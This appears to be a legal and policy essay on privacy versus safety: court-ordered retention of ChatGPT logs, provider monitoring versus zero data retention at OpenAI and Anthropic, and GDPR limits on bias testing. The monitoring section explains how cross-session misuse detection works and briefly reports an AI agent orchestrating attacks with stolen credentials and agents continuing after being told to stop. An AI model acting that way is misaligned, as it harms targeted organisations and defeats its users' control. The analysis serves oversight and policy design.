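The order did not affect all customers equally. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out which services it covered. (The API is the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.)

| Service | OpenAI's usual practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | Kept them |
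| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets the customer set the period, then removes deleted chats within 30 days | No change |
| Standard API | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Kept them |
| API with zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | No change, as there was nothing to keep |

According to OpenAI, the preserved data was kept in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The company also said it did not hand the data to the newspapers automatically. This account is consistent with the order, which required OpenAI to segregate the data but not to disclose it.

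The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that the company would also keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

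In October OpenAI described the remaining store as "limited historical" data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the second half of that month had not yet been removed when the order arrived.

### Was it a strict conflict for European users?

For an ordinary American user, the order mostly overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats. OpenAI's retention policy already made an exception for data it must keep for legal reasons, so keeping a deleted chat under a court order did not break the policy. A company's contracts with business customers might be stricter, but a private agreement does not excuse anyone from obeying a court.

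European users have a statutory right to erasure, and its exception for legal obligations does not cover an American court's order. That left OpenAI with the exception for legal claims, which is not limited to claims in European courts. A defendant that destroys evidence can damage its own defence, but the exception applies only to data that is necessary for the claim. The order covered deleted chats about divorces and skin rashes as well as those about newspapers, and OpenAI had told the court there was no reason to think any of them would advance the case. It would have been hard for OpenAI to then argue to a European regulator that the chats were necessary.

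Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment requiring a company to transfer or disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, between the court's country and the EU or a member state. The article does not rule out the GDPR's other grounds for transfer, such as Article 49, which permits transfers necessary for legal claims, although the GDPR's preamble describes these as occasional.

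So Article 48 is not an absolute ban, and it does not fit the May order well, because it concerns transfer and disclosure and the order required OpenAI to store chats. It would matter more if OpenAI had to move European chats to the United States for storage, or hand them to the newspapers. The article does make clear that an American order alone is not a sufficient reason under EU law to disclose Europeans' data.

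The answer therefore depends on which deleted chats the exception for legal claims covered. If it covered all of them, OpenAI could obey both the court and the GDPR. If it covered only chats with some plausible link to the case, which seems the better reading, OpenAI faced a strict conflict over the rest for about four and a half months. The court had ordered it to keep them whatever privacy law required, and the GDPR required it to erase them when a user validly asked. Like the drug makers in *PLIVA*, OpenAI could not resolve the conflict without someone else's permission.

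The October agreement removed the problem without a ruling on it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, say that European, Swiss and British conversations were excluded for "privacy compliance". This explanation is a natural one, but it comes from a law firm. OpenAI told users only that it had to follow the law and that the newspapers' demand did not match its privacy standards, without saying whether the order broke the GDPR.

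A narrower order might have avoided most of this. The later exclusion suggests that OpenAI could sort chats by region. Keeping a random sample of deleted chats from other regions for a few weeks could have shown whether they contained more copied journalism than chats users hadn't deleted. Wang had invited proposals of roughly this kind. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, so that they can offer a judge something specific.

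### The 20 million conversations

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over to the newspapers. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspapers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Lee (2026) points out in *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* that OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but the two sides disagreed about whether the newspapers should receive the whole sample.

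OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 that it still held, not from the chats preserved under the May order. It spent more than two months removing names, passwords and other identifying details. It then offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and hand over only the matches and general statistics on how people had used ChatGPT, but the newspapers refused.

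Wang's *Order* (2025) of 7 November gave them the whole sample. In her view, OpenAI had not explained why its de-identification and the court's existing confidentiality order did not provide enough protection. She also noted that OpenAI had defended its sampling method by citing a music publishers' case against Anthropic, a rival AI company. The judge in that case had used Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate sample size, and later ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of five million records.

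The formula for sample size helps to explain why the numbers are so large. Estimating a share *p* within a margin *e* takes about *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² records, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced an article, measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 9.6 million chats. Someone would therefore have to search millions of chats, but the calculation doesn't settle whether the newspapers' experts need to receive the irrelevant ones.

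On 2 December, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Shortly afterwards, she also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of law* (2025) of 10 December. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

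OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the newspapers from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. Article 48 is more relevant to this handover than to the preservation order, because the handover is a disclosure. If the de-identification made the chats truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to them, but removing names may not be enough because people describe their lives to chatbots in such detail. OpenAI has not said whether the sample includes European conversations.

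In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently discovered these logs and that the parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards for the handover.

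In July the newspapers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. If the allegation about search tools is true, OpenAI could perhaps have found the relevant chats much earlier, with less intrusion on everyone else. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November 2026.

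### Effects on safety

Deleted chats can be valuable to an investigator. Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot's help has good reason to delete the conversation, and after a suicide the deleted messages may be the only record of the model's responses. The order preserved several months of deleted chats, but OpenAI's staff could open them only to meet legal obligations, so they could not search the chats for dangerous behaviour or use them to improve the model's safeguards. The main safety benefit one can claim for keeping the chats is that a court might one day order a search of them in a case about an injury or a death, but this is conjecture.

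The risk of a breach is also an inference, but it is easier to see. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and the preserved chats include many that people deleted because they were sensitive. The 20 million conversations carry a separate risk because opposing lawyers and their consultants can now access them. OpenAI warned about this exposure but did not report a leak of either set of chats.

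OpenAI's own policy also contributed to the exposure, because the company had kept tens of billions of other conversations under it. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data."

The order also gave business customers a reason to prefer arrangements that leave no record. A law firm using the standard API learned that OpenAI was keeping its prompts indefinitely, while a competing firm with zero data retention was unaffected. Such arrangements also give OpenAI less to examine when it looks for misuse. Some customers probably switched, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show it.

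The evidence of an effect on OpenAI's design plans is firmer. In its November 2025 statement on the 20 million chats, OpenAI said it was speeding up its security and privacy work. Its long-term plans included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts messages so that others, including OpenAI, cannot read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI did not explain how the automated systems would examine messages that the company could not read. If the systems missed a dangerous conversation, OpenAI's investigators might have no readable copy to review.

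## Monitoring for misuse versus zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) kept some business customers' conversations out of reach of the preservation order, but it also meant that nobody at OpenAI could look back through them for signs of misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic decided this was too risky for its most capable models and began keeping every customer's prompts and answers for 30 days. Many businesses objected, and by November both companies offered systems in which the customer keeps the records and software searches them for misuse.

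Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's computers must still process a prompt to answer it, and automatic filters can check the prompt at the same time. The provider promises only that it will not keep the prompt or the answer afterwards. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its filters flag as possible child abuse material, which it keeps because US law requires it to report them.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms want ZDR

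The law seldom requires ZDR, though companies that ask for it often cite the law. Suppose an American hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets the hospital share records with an outside company that signs a "business associate agreement", a contract to protect them. HIPAA does not require the company to delete the records at once. OpenAI's developer documentation says that customers with such an agreement may send patient data to eligible services "even if data is retained". ZDR does make the hospital's work easier, because there is one fewer copy of the records to lose.

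A European hospital has a stronger argument. An AI company that only answers the hospital's prompts is normally a processor. If it also stores those prompts to look for misuse of its model, it arguably decides the purpose itself, which would make it a controller. Security may well count as a legitimate interest, but that alone does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing health data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls provider retention "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records, which seems about right.

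Law firms have a professional duty of confidentiality, and they worry about legal privilege, the right to withhold communications between lawyer and client from a court. Lawyers have stored files with outside companies for decades, so storage alone rarely breaches the duty. A stranger reading the file is more serious. Banks similarly must protect customers' information and supervise their suppliers, and they restrict who may see information that could move share prices.

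Other reasons are contractual or internal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what more than 100 businesses told the company. A business that adds another supplier of this kind has to notify its own customers and update its contracts with them. It also has internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data. Many businesses accepted that a person should check suspicious activity but wanted their own staff to do it, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. This account comes from a company promoting a product, but it helps explain why the designs that followed concentrate on keeping the provider's staff from seeing the text.

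Some customers want zero data retention even when the law doesn't require it. A manufacturer, for example, may not want any supplier to hold its source code or business plans.

### What obliges the provider to monitor

The duty to monitor comes most directly from the provider's own policy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic adds safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level.

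The AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risk of the largest general-purpose models. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for these models, which is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code lists monitoring inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure, but does not require companies to keep customers' prompts for any particular length of time.

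California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, doesn't set a retention period either. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that wrote 30-day retention into its framework and then ignored it would therefore violate the statute. The developer could change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons.

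Neither law therefore required Anthropic to adopt its 30-day rule, and hardly any law required its customers to refuse it. The company's policy conflicted with its customers' contracts, and this conflict was in substance a trade-off. The provider can meet its safety duties in several ways, some of which reveal less customer data than others.

### Why one request is not enough

Filters that check one request at a time work well when the request is plainly dangerous, but badly when each request looks ordinary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access. Thousands of engineers ask each of these questions for good reasons, but the two together may point to an attack.

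A simplified calculation shows how much linking a user's requests can help identify attackers. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as a legitimate user to send a certain kind of request. The odds that a given user is an attacker are initially 1 to 9,999. Each such request doubles the odds, so after *n* requests they are 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 9,999. After one request, the odds are about 1 to 5,000. After ten, they are 1,024 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10.

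For example, suppose one of 10,000 users is an attacker, and that all of the attacker's requests are of this kind, as are half of each legitimate user's. A filter that looks at a single request flags the attacker and about 5,000 innocent people, too many for reviewers to examine carefully. A legitimate user sends ten such requests in a row only about once in 1,024 times, so a system that looks for ten in a row flags the attacker and about 10 innocent people, few enough for reviewers to examine carefully.

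The calculation assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the user is an attacker, so one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests are rarely independent. A security engineer who tests her employer's software asks suspicious-looking questions all day, so her second question adds very little evidence to the first. If ten requests were completely dependent on one another, they would count as one, and the odds would stay at 1 to 5,000. Actual traffic falls somewhere between these extremes, so linking requests helps, but less than the calculation suggests.

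If a provider automatically suspended every user whose odds of being an attacker were 1 to 10, it would suspend ten legitimate users for each attacker. A person therefore has to review the flagged cases, and Anthropic agrees that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

Linking requests requires some kind of memory, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade news report. But the provider may not need to keep the text. The calculation above needs only one running number per user, and a provider could update that number after each request and then delete the text. However, this method finds only patterns the provider already knows. When investigators discover a new kind of attack, they need the older text to find out who else has used it.

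There is good evidence that attacks of this kind happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The example supports monitoring across sessions, but it does not show that the attackers used a ZDR account or that single-request filters would have missed them.

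### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the reaction

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a new rule that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers from both versions for 30 days, including those from customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data would stay with the cloud company. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

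By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

Market research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned businesses that the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. The rule applied only to the new models. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, eligible customers could still use older ones with ZDR. Unless a contract promised ZDR on all future models, Anthropic probably did not breach it by refusing to offer the new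 ones on the old terms. But a bank that had built its security approvals around ZDR would still have to give it up to use the better model.

Forrester also observed that the 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now closely related. The matching number is weak evidence for this, and the order, as Forrester describes it, set up a voluntary framework for sharing models before release, not customers' prompts.

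The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft, which resells the model, reportedly told its employees not to use it for work. The report, in Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), is weakly sourced, and it implies but does not show that data retention was the reason.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but believed that retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

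### OpenAI's answer and Anthropic's change

About a week later, OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only across several interactions, and also mentioned the risk that an agent continues to act after the user has told it to stop. But it argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations, or with their commitments to the people they serve. The Next Web reports that *The Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers.

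According to Gogia, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how much original text a provider needs beyond the warning signal. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* both attribute the change to customer pressure, and Anthropic acknowledged customers' feedback. OpenAI's preview 13 days earlier may have affected the timing, but it is less likely to have led to the design, because Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 companies, including the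 largest American banks, and such work takes longer than 13 days.

CX Today's headline is slightly overstated, because Anthropic kept the 30-day rule as its default. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports more accurately that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but that they can store it in their own cloud under their own retention policies.

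EFS was not ready in September, so in the meantime Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. The public beta began in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November, and Pogorelec wrote two days later that support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

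### Who holds the data, the keys and the alert

The phrase "zero data retention" obscures differences between the systems. OpenAI's developer documentation from November describes three arrangements, and OpenAI stores data in two of them.

| Design | Who stores the data? | Who holds the keys? | Who sees an alert? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Anthropic |
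| Anthropic's EFS, with every option on | The customer | The customer | The customer's security team | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | The customer | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | As above | As above |
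| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its filters flag | OpenAI, since its staff can read that content | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI |

In EFS, automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which Pogorelec says contains no prompts or answers. The customer's analyst receives the warning, then looks up the conversations in the customer's own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its environment.

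Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company could move its logs to its own cloud and still let Anthropic's reviewers check flagged cases. Regulated customers are likely to turn on all three. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, as saying the bank helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them.

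OpenAI keeps more power over enforcement. Its automated systems report the type and severity of the activity they detect, and the company can act on that alone. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can appeal, but may have to show OpenAI the conversations to prove it. A hospital might then have to choose between losing its access and revealing patient data, although it could perhaps remove the names first.

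OpenAI's customers also have a weaker contractual right to ZDR than the August announcement suggests. The company's documentation lets it make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It can impose Safety Retention, under which staff may read content that its filters flag, when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Written notice is useful to customers, but it doesn't give them the predictability that the announcement promised.

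According to the documentation, Private Retention for one service may keep flagged content and only a sample of other requests. Sampling saves storage and exposes less data, but it weakens the evidence. If a provider kept a random half of the ten requests in the earlier example, the odds would fall from about 1:10 to about 1:312.

### Can software read what the staff cannot?

Private Retention raises the same question as OpenAI's plan to encrypt consumers' chats, which is who could read the text while it is decrypted for monitoring. Encryption with a customer's key protects stored text, but a monitoring program has to decrypt that text to analyse it, and somebody operates the computer that runs the program.

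One possible answer is confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a program so that the computer's owner cannot see the data inside. A related technique, remote attestation, uses the chip to provide cryptographic evidence of which program is running, so a customer can check the program before releasing its keys. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, argues that both techniques can support strong safety checks without routine human access. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the customer has not yet checked each new version of the monitoring program.

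*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more cautious view of these systems. According to the essay, they bring real privacy benefits but don't provide the guarantee of end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

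In August, The Next Web pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim before the company published its technical white paper. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to that paper. OpenAI can explain the design in a paper, but customers would need an independent inspection of the running system to know that nobody at the company can read their text. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that such systems might help banks and hospitals meet privacy rules, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators say.

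### The effect on safety

The June rule preserved monitoring by limiting access to newer models. A bank that could not accept retention had to stay on an older, somewhat less capable model, which was inconvenient but hardly made anyone less safe.

The temporary return of ZDR in September is harder to defend on Anthropic's own reasoning. Anthropic had called retention essential in August, yet a few weeks later it offered some customers its most capable public model without it. Real-time filters and Anthropic's enforcement systems still covered this traffic but had no stored history to search. Anthropic limited the risk by restricting ZDR to eligible customers' internal business applications and reserving the right to withdraw it, though some products could extend it to their own business customers. A large bank is unlikely to misuse the model, but criminals could do so through the bank's account.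 Anthropic had itself warned that criminals steal business customers' credentials and that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

The permanent system restores the monitoring but alerts the customer instead of Anthropic, and whether this is safer depends on who is responsible for the problem. If a thief has stolen a company's credentials, or an agent has broken into a database that its user never asked it to touch, the company is the victim and wants to stop the damage. Its security team also knows things that Anthropic does not, such as whether an engineer who asks suspicious questions about a system has a contract to test it. Alerting the customer probably works better in these cases.

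Sending alerts to the customer works less well if the customer itself, or someone senior in it, is misusing the model, because the people who receive the alert may not want to act on it. A small firm without a security team may also leave alerts unread. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) summarised Anthropic's position as privacy equivalent to ZDR while "still allowing the company to police malicious use". Anthropic's own announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there", and doesn't say whether Anthropic receives a copy. OpenAI's design handles misuse by the customer or its senior staff better, at least in theory, because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can cut off the account.

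Both systems shift most of the investigation to the customer. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR had moved this burden without removing it, and that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not give a company a forensic record. A bank that chooses customer storage therefore has to decide how long to keep the data, who may open it and how to preserve it after an incident. The customer also has to balance traceability against data minimisation for the records in its cloud, and a court's preservation order might apply to them.

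Two other losses receive less attention. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the data in EFS to train its models or its classifiers, the programs that recognise misuse. This reassures customers, but a new method of attack found at one bank will not improve protection at the others unless someone at the bank tells Anthropic about it. The second loss is that attacks on several organisations at once, like the operation against roughly 50, may be harder to detect. A provider with all the records can notice the same unusual pattern at many customers. If each customer holds its own records and receives its own alerts, each may see only a fragment that looks harmless. Neither company's announcement explains whether its system can connect activity at different customers.

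Having customers store their own prompts, however, improves privacy considerably. Thirty days of prompts from banks, hospitals and law firms would attract thieves if kept in one place, and customer storage splits them up. Some customers will have weaker security than Anthropic, but a single breach would expose far less.

It is unknown how much safety the companies gave up for this, because neither announcement gives the number of attacks the provider caught only by linking requests, or how often customers respond to alerts. Anthropic could supply the first figure. Since June, it has kept other business customers' data for 30 days, and it could count the confirmed cases in that data that its single-request filters missed.

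## Testing for bias versus limits on collecting sensitive data

Suppose a recruitment tool accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 30 of 100 from another. The acceptance rates are 40 and 30 per cent, but the gap is not visible in the overall rate of 39 per cent. The company can find it only if it knows each applicant's ethnic group. Unlike OpenAI, which already held the chats that the American court told it to keep, a company that wants to test for ethnic bias often has no data on ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts collecting it.

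Even with perfect records, this gap would be hard to interpret. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a difference of ten points or more about one time in twenty. With twice as many applicants and the same two rates, that probability falls below one in a hundred. A useful test therefore needs sensitive data about a fairly large number of people, but data minimisation requires the company to collect as little as it can.

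### Why leaving the field out does not remove bias

A tool with no information about ethnicity can still discriminate by it. As van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, other details, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose the tool ignores ethnicity but accepts 22 per cent of applicants from one district and 42 per cent from everywhere else. If 10 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group live in that district, the acceptance rates are again 40 and 30 per cent. Deleting the ethnicity field does not close this gap and makes it harder to find.

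Van Bekkum adapts another example from a real audit in the Netherlands. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and it uses an algorithm to pick out students who may have lied about their address. The algorithm's inputs are the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. These inputs don't include ethnicity, but together they may predict it, and the agency needs ethnicity data to check whether they do.

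EU equality law forbids indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. A company can therefore break the law without intending to or knowing it.

### What the GDPR prevented

EU equality directives prohibit discrimination based on age, sex, disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but the GDPR's ban on processing special category data, in Article 9, does not cover age or sex. *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (De Luca and Federico, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that a company can therefore test for bias against women or older people on the GDPR's ordinary grounds, such as legitimate interests.

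For ethnicity, the obvious exception to the ban is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and someone applying for a job or a mortgage may fear that refusing will count against her. Most other exceptions that might help require an EU or national law that permits the processing. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that permitted it for bias testing.

In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could, and must, change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The company wanted to check how the algorithm treated non-white users. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that many users might refuse consent to the use of their sensitive data, and those who agreed would probably not be representative. The exception that legislators were then planning for the AI Act would not have helped, because it covered only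 high-risk systems, which dating apps are not.

Breeze probably did not face a strict conflict, though it came close. Equality law required the company not to discriminate but did not specify how to check for discrimination. Breeze could have changed its matching rules without ethnicity data, although it would not have known whether the change worked.

Article 10(2)(f) and (g) of the AI Act add an express duty for providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures against those biases. These duties will apply to makers of hiring tools from December 2027.

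### The dispute over Article 10(5)

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the GDPR had no EU-level exemption for bias detection and that the draft Act offered one, though only to providers of high-risk systems. That exemption became Article 10(5), which allowed those providers, under six conditions, to process special category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

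Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act by itself allowed companies to use sensitive data to test for bias. De Luca and Federico wrote that a company also had to satisfy one of the grounds in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, because the AI Act was not meant to affect the GDPR. On that reading, the AI Act did not help a company that could not get valid consent.

They also reported the opposite argument, that Article 10(5) of the AI Act itself supplies the ground that Article 9 of the GDPR requires. Article 9(2)(g) allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if an EU or national law provides for it, in a proportionate way and with suitable safeguards. On this argument, the AI Act is such a law and fighting discrimination is such an interest. Van Bekkum takes this view, and *It's complicated* (2025) also treats Article 10(5) as a legal basis that gives providers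 a right as well as a burden.

The second reading is more convincing. The first would give Article 10(5) almost no effect, and the rule that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR always contained an exception for that provision. Still, a briefing for Parliament described the position as uncertain, so a company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate over collecting the data.

Processing special category data also requires one of the general grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act*, a note on the draft Act by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, said that private companies probably could not rely on the "public interest" ground. Van Bekkum suggests the ground of legal obligation instead, because a provider that must examine its data for bias may process the data needed to do so.

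### What changed in July 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace Article 10(5) with a broader permission, Article 4a. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued in January 2026. They accepted that undetected bias may do wider harm than the testing, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might hurt people.

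But they had three main objections. The Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, and they wanted the stricter standard restored for all systems. They also wanted clear limits for systems that are not high-risk, so that companies could use sensitive data only where bias threatened sufficiently serious harm. And they found the word "may" in the proposal ambiguous, because it could mean that the new users were allowed to test for bias or required to.

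The legislature accepted much of this advice:

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data? | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | As proposed |
| How great must the need be? | Strictly necessary | Necessary, or necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
| Which biases count? | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Unclear for the new users | As in 2024, for all users |
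| Is there a duty to test? | Yes, under Article 10(2) | Unclear for the new users | Only for providers of high-risk systems, under Article 10(2) |

In the preamble to the final text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislature calls the old provision a "legal basis" and describes bias detection as a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, which should settle the main dispute. The preamble gives only one example of a system outside the high-risk list, a scoring tool for public permits and licences. The legislature did not add the separate test of seriousness that the data protection bodies wanted. Breeze could now rely on Article 4a if it met the conditions.

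Article 4a has applied since late July 2026, well ahead of the duty to test, so that providers can prepare. But a provider that tests today cannot yet rely on legal obligation as its ground for processing the data, and an employer that tests voluntarily may never be able to. A private company would probably rely on legitimate interests instead. Van Bekkum warns that if too many people then object, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

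### How the conditions work

Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a measure is "strictly necessary" only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim, and the aim itself must be precise. Van Bekkum concludes that providers must decide in advance which biases they will look for and how they will look for them, and should often test a sample instead of the full dataset. If the hiring tool had 50,000 applicants, a random sample of 2,200 would contain about 200 from the smaller group. That would be enough to distinguish a ten-point gap from chance, so the company would struggle to justify collecting everyone's ethnicity.

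Article 4a also keeps the six conditions from Article 10(5). The company must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with the best available methods, including pseudonymisation;
- control and document who has access;
- keep other parties from receiving or opening the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
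- record why it needed the data.

Most of these conditions restate or sharpen general GDPR principles. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects ethnicity data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses it for something else, which breaks both laws.

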